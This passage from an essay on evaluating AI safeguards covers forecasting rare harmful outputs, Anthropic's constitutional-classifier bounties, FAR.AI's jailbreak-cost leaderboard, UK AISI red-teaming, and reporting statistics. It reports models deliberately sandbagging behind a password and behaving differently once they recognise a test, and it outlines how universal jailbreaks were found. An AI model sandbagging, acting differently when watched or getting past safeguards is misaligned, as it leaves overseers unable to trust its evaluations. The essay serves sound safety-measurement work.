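Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict failures in up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. Larger sets of queries tend to contain worse ones, and the researchers found that the worst probability, p, rises with the number of queries, n, in a fairly regular way:

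−ln p = C × n^(−d)

They estimate the constants C and d from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to a larger n. Suppose the most effective of 100 queries works once in 10,000 tries and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, the most effective of 100,000 will work about 2 per cent of the time.

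In the main experiments, a helpful-only model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

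Some of the misses were much larger. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

To save computing power, most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

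The method assumes that the queries in the test and in real use come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. But both red teamers and real attackers often adapt. The curve may also change shape beyond the range the researchers could check, and real use can involve billions of queries. The forecasts are therefore more useful for predicting what will happen when many people make similar requests than what one inventive attacker will do.

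Measuring the probabilities can itself be expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by adjusting a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the unsafe version and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

The average weight, with harmless answers counting as zero, is an estimate of how often the original model would give a harmful answer. With 500 samples, this method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 for a single query. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many samples.

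They also showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 requests when they took its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The models were small, and another model judged the answers. The method also needs access to the weights, so most outside testers could not use it on a closed model.

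Both methods are consistent with Kaur's arithmetic, which applies when each prompt yields only a pass or a fail. They collect more information from each prompt, and Jones and colleagues also make an assumption about the shape of the curve. For a rare harm, such a forecast is probably more informative than a test without failures on a few hundred prompts, if the report states the assumption and the size of past forecasting errors.

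### The numbers to report

Kaur reviewed nine public reports on AI models and found only one result that gave both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials for a rate of harm. None of the reports described how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur's own template has 22 fields, but a reader can do most of the calculations in this section with these:

- the number of independent trials, and what counts as one
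- the number of failures, counted in the same unit
- the number of responses per prompt, the number of groups of related prompts, and the correlation within them
- the upper confidence bound, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided
- how often the same procedure succeeded against a model known to be unsafe and against an acceptable one

The report also has to say where the prompts came from, since no number can show whether they resemble real use.

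*PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how chatbots adapt to a user's state of mind, shows how little space the basic figures take: 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.61 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval from 1.94 to 6.10 per cent. For a clean test, the shop's entry might read:

> We sent the assistant 520 requests for the discount code, ten from each of 52 templates written by our staff, and sampled one reply to each. None revealed the code. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of disclosure is 0.57 per cent if the requests are independent, and about 0.8 per cent if the correlation within templates is 0.1. A version without the instruction to keep the code secret revealed it 47 times in response to the same requests. We have not measured the rate for an assistant we know to be acceptable, and we did not test languages other than English.

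## Whether the testers tried hard enough

The online shop's staff wrote their 520 requests in advance, so none built on the assistant's replies. A fraudster who wanted the discount code could study each refusal, change approach and keep going for weeks. The shop can learn very little from a bound of 0.57 per cent about whether that person would succeed.

Real attackers may have more time, skill, attempts or computing power than the testers. Some testers get only days with a model, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the company offers it. If 10,000 people try for half an hour each, they put in 5,000 hours, slightly more than Anthropic's estimate for a two-month bounty programme. Defences that stopped fixed attacks have also failed against attacks that adapt to them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* reports the same pattern.

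Testers can have advantages that real attackers lack. The firms that attacked GPT-5.6 could see how its classifiers had labelled each attempt, which no customer can. A null result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers compare with the attackers in the threat model.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has tested one set of safeguards, its constitutional classifiers, unusually openly. These are filters that run alongside a model. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

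*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the bounty programme for a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got all ten answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as a helpful-only model's answers. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417).

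None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, so some harmful information got through. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even with all their jailbreaks combined. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let text through after the filter had flagged it. Anthropic did not count this against the classifiers, though a real attacker could also have used the error.

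This was good evidence that a motivated crowd could not easily find a universal jailbreak for the prototype, but it did not show that none existed. Participants earned nothing extra for getting more than half the detail, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. It also did not show that the filters would work in a real product, because the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

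Anthropic then revised the classifiers to refuse far fewer harmless requests, and in February 2025 it invited the public to attack a protected version of Claude for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's post on the project, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so over the next two days and shared $55,000. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

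This result cannot be compared directly with the bounty programme's, because the questions were different. Members of the public also learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the filters.

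*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions. The original output filter read an answer without the question, and the new design reads the two together. Red teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to a system of the older design, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new design's rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be luck. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

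To save computing power, Anthropic next put a filter that uses little of it in front of one that uses a lot. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak that got this version to answer in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The latest version in the paper also uses the model's internal activations. It is far more practical than the prototype and flags only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew full detail from it, but that is less than half the time the public spent on the 2025 demonstration.

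### Effort in expert hours

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate like this shows progress against attacks the developer already has. Another way to measure robustness is by how much work it takes to find a new successful attack.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long it took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes for the older system, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The newer system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In 2026 it needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude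 Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, thinks the time taken to break a model is a "pretty rough metric". *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the example of a model that took about five hours to break in biology and 10 minutes in other areas. A single figure for that model would be misleading, and a developer could choose to report only the five hours. Davies also says that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defences have improved. If the same team needs seven hours both this year and next, the safeguards will therefore probably have become stronger.

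How much an hour of testing is worth also depends on the tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team using its own software to send a model thousands of automated prompts. Testers can try far more prompts in an hour with such software than by typing, and the reported hours may leave out the months it took to build. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Once such a method exists, much of the cost of an attack is computing.

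### Effort in money

FAR.AI measures robustness by that price. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four leading models in July 2026. Software combined known jailbreaking methods at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one area. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it in any area where it failed on more than half.

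| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Estimated cost for an attacker who needs only one, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |
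| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |

The average cost is the money spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks. The figures in the last column are for a hypothetical attacker who tries random attacks one at a time, drops unpromising ones early and stops at the first that proves reliable. They are also adjusted for near-duplicate attacks.

The choice of method affects which areas appear cheapest to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cybersecurity as Grok's cheapest area by the simple average, at $24. By the other estimate, cybersecurity is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok failed, at $206. But Grok remained the cheapest model to break, followed by Gemini, under every setting the researchers tried.

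The cost of an attack found by one method is only an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack, because another attacker may know a cheaper method. For example, about 6 per cent of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77 per cent of those guided by the expert, so someone with that expertise would usually need to build only one or two attacks to get a universal one.

Someone starting from nothing would pay more than $58 to use the same method, because that figure excludes wages and the cost of obtaining FAR.AI's software. The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether the instructions would work.

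For the two models that withstood the attacks, $14,200 is a minimum cost only for this kind of search. The reasoning resembles the rule of three in statistics. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, up to about 3 in 1,000 similar attacks still could be, so an attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try more than 300 attacks.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the comparison is least informative about the two models that did best. UK AISI, for instance, broke GPT-5.6.

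### Testing the testers

One way to find out whether a team is good enough is to give it a problem whose answer somebody else knows. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind, in which investigators audited a model with a deliberately hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise inspired by it.

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave some models odd behaviors, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the models had been trained.

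In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations, but could not train the models. It classified one model correctly, but missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models of sandbagging.

The second phase added 80 person-hours and allowed the team to train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's hidden ability, and the team caught the sandbagger it had previously missed. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging.

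A new kind of access helped more in this exercise than 160 hours of work without it. But there was only one blue team, and the red team had trained the models specifically to fool it, so the results can't be used as general detection rates. *AuditBench*, which has 56 models, is better suited to estimating those rates.

Before a red team attacks new safeguards, the developer could test that team by planting a weakness in a copy of the system and seeing whether the team finds it.

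### Models that recognise a test

Even a skilled team can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to Forkast's report on the documentation for GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research found signs of this recognition in 41.1 per cent of samples when the model reasoned at high effort.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 tests but recognises 411 of them as tests. If recognition alone could explain its good behaviour in those 411, only the other 589 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises modestly, from about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, but this calculation assumes that testers can tell which tests the model recognised.

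Testers usually look in what the model writes, including its reasoning, for signs that it has recognised a test or is underperforming on purpose. UK AISI used an automated monitor to read more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests. The monitor found no model planning to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. This is one reason it matters that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

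Developers can also make tests harder for a model to recognise, for example by basing them on real work, as OpenAI did with its internal coding tasks. Recognition distorts results most in tests of how a model behaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. It is less of a problem when testers attack a separate filter that applies the same rules to everyone. It can still distort results for the model's own refusals, if the model refuses more readily when it identifies a prompt as a likely test.

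### A safety case for safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument that something is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. UK AISI published an example for safeguards against misuse in May 2025. For a model with dangerous knowledge of chemistry, a developer might argue that release would add little to the risk of a chemical attack:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could make it wrong |
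|---|---|---|
| The developer knows how much the model could help without safeguards | Capability tests on a helpful-only version | Weak elicitation or sandbagging |
| Getting past the safeguards takes at least 100 hours of expert work | Attacks by several teams that have found planted weaknesses | A cheaper method that nobody tried |
| Hardly anyone who wants such a weapon could or would do that work | The threat model | Somebody skilled publishes a jailbreak |
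| The developer would find and fix a published jailbreak quickly | Monitoring and records of past repairs | Attackers keep it secret, or already have the weights |

Red teaming mainly supports the second step. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of specialised chip time to search for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks, so OpenAI could reasonably claim at most that finding one took a lot of work.

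The third step, which connects effort to real-world risk, is the weakest. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the connection with a model of a scientific process that has many steps. Their best red teamer answered six of the ten questions in full detail, so they assume that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were useless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be:

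0.6^10 = 0.006

Sharma and colleagues model an attacker who has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps. They present the model as an illustration, not an estimate. The attacker's chance of getting through all ten steps is 0.6 per cent, so imperfect safeguards could still prevent most attempts. But the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each. With three independent tries per step, the chance of a detailed answer rises to 93.6 per cent, and the chance of getting through all ten steps rises to about 52 per cent. A novice may not be able to tell which answer is correct, which would reduce the chance again.

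OpenAI similarly argues that, for GPT-5.6, severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and its safeguards place barriers throughout that chain. This is convincing if an attacker has to overcome each barrier separately. But a universal jailbreak may overcome many barriers at once, which is why developers pay so much for universal jailbreaks.

Average effort can also be misleading, because if a jailbreak takes an expert 100 hours to find and five minutes to copy, only one expert has to find it. A developer needs to know how likely anyone is to find and share a jailbreak, and how quickly the developer could respond. An attacker may also give up on a well-defended model and use a less well-defended one. That reduces the harm done with the developer's model, but not necessarily the harm to the public.

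### When to stop testing

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of hours. It makes budgets predictable and lets developers compare campaigns, provided the testers have similar skills and access. But the number is usually arbitrary. Anthropic's demonstration lasted seven days and produced a universal jailbreak, but it would have produced none if it had stopped after five.

Developers can instead continue until testers stop finding anything new. This rule responds to what the tests reveal, but testers may also stop finding things because they are tired or out of ideas. The demonstration would have misled anyone using this rule too. Bringing in a new team is a useful check. Testing of GPT-5.6 was not finished by this rule at release, since UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks. OpenAI said it would continue automated red teaming while the public used the model.

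Another rule is to require that a successful attack cost more than a set amount. Suppose a leaked discount code would earn a fraudster at most $2,000 before the shop noticed and changed it, and the fraudster's time is worth $50 an hour. An attack that took more than 40 hours would lose money, so the shop could pay a skilled tester to try for 40 hours. If the tester gets the code in 10 hours, an attack costs at most $500, and the shop has to fix the weakness and repeat the test, preferably with a new tester. If the tester fails, the shop has some evidence that this kind of attack would lose money, though another tester might find a quicker way.

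A cost target is the best of the three rules when the threat model supplies a figure, because it ties the amount of testing to a particular attacker. Nobody can work out a comparable break-even point for chemical weapons. A determined group may not care about profit, and a government could outspend any red team.
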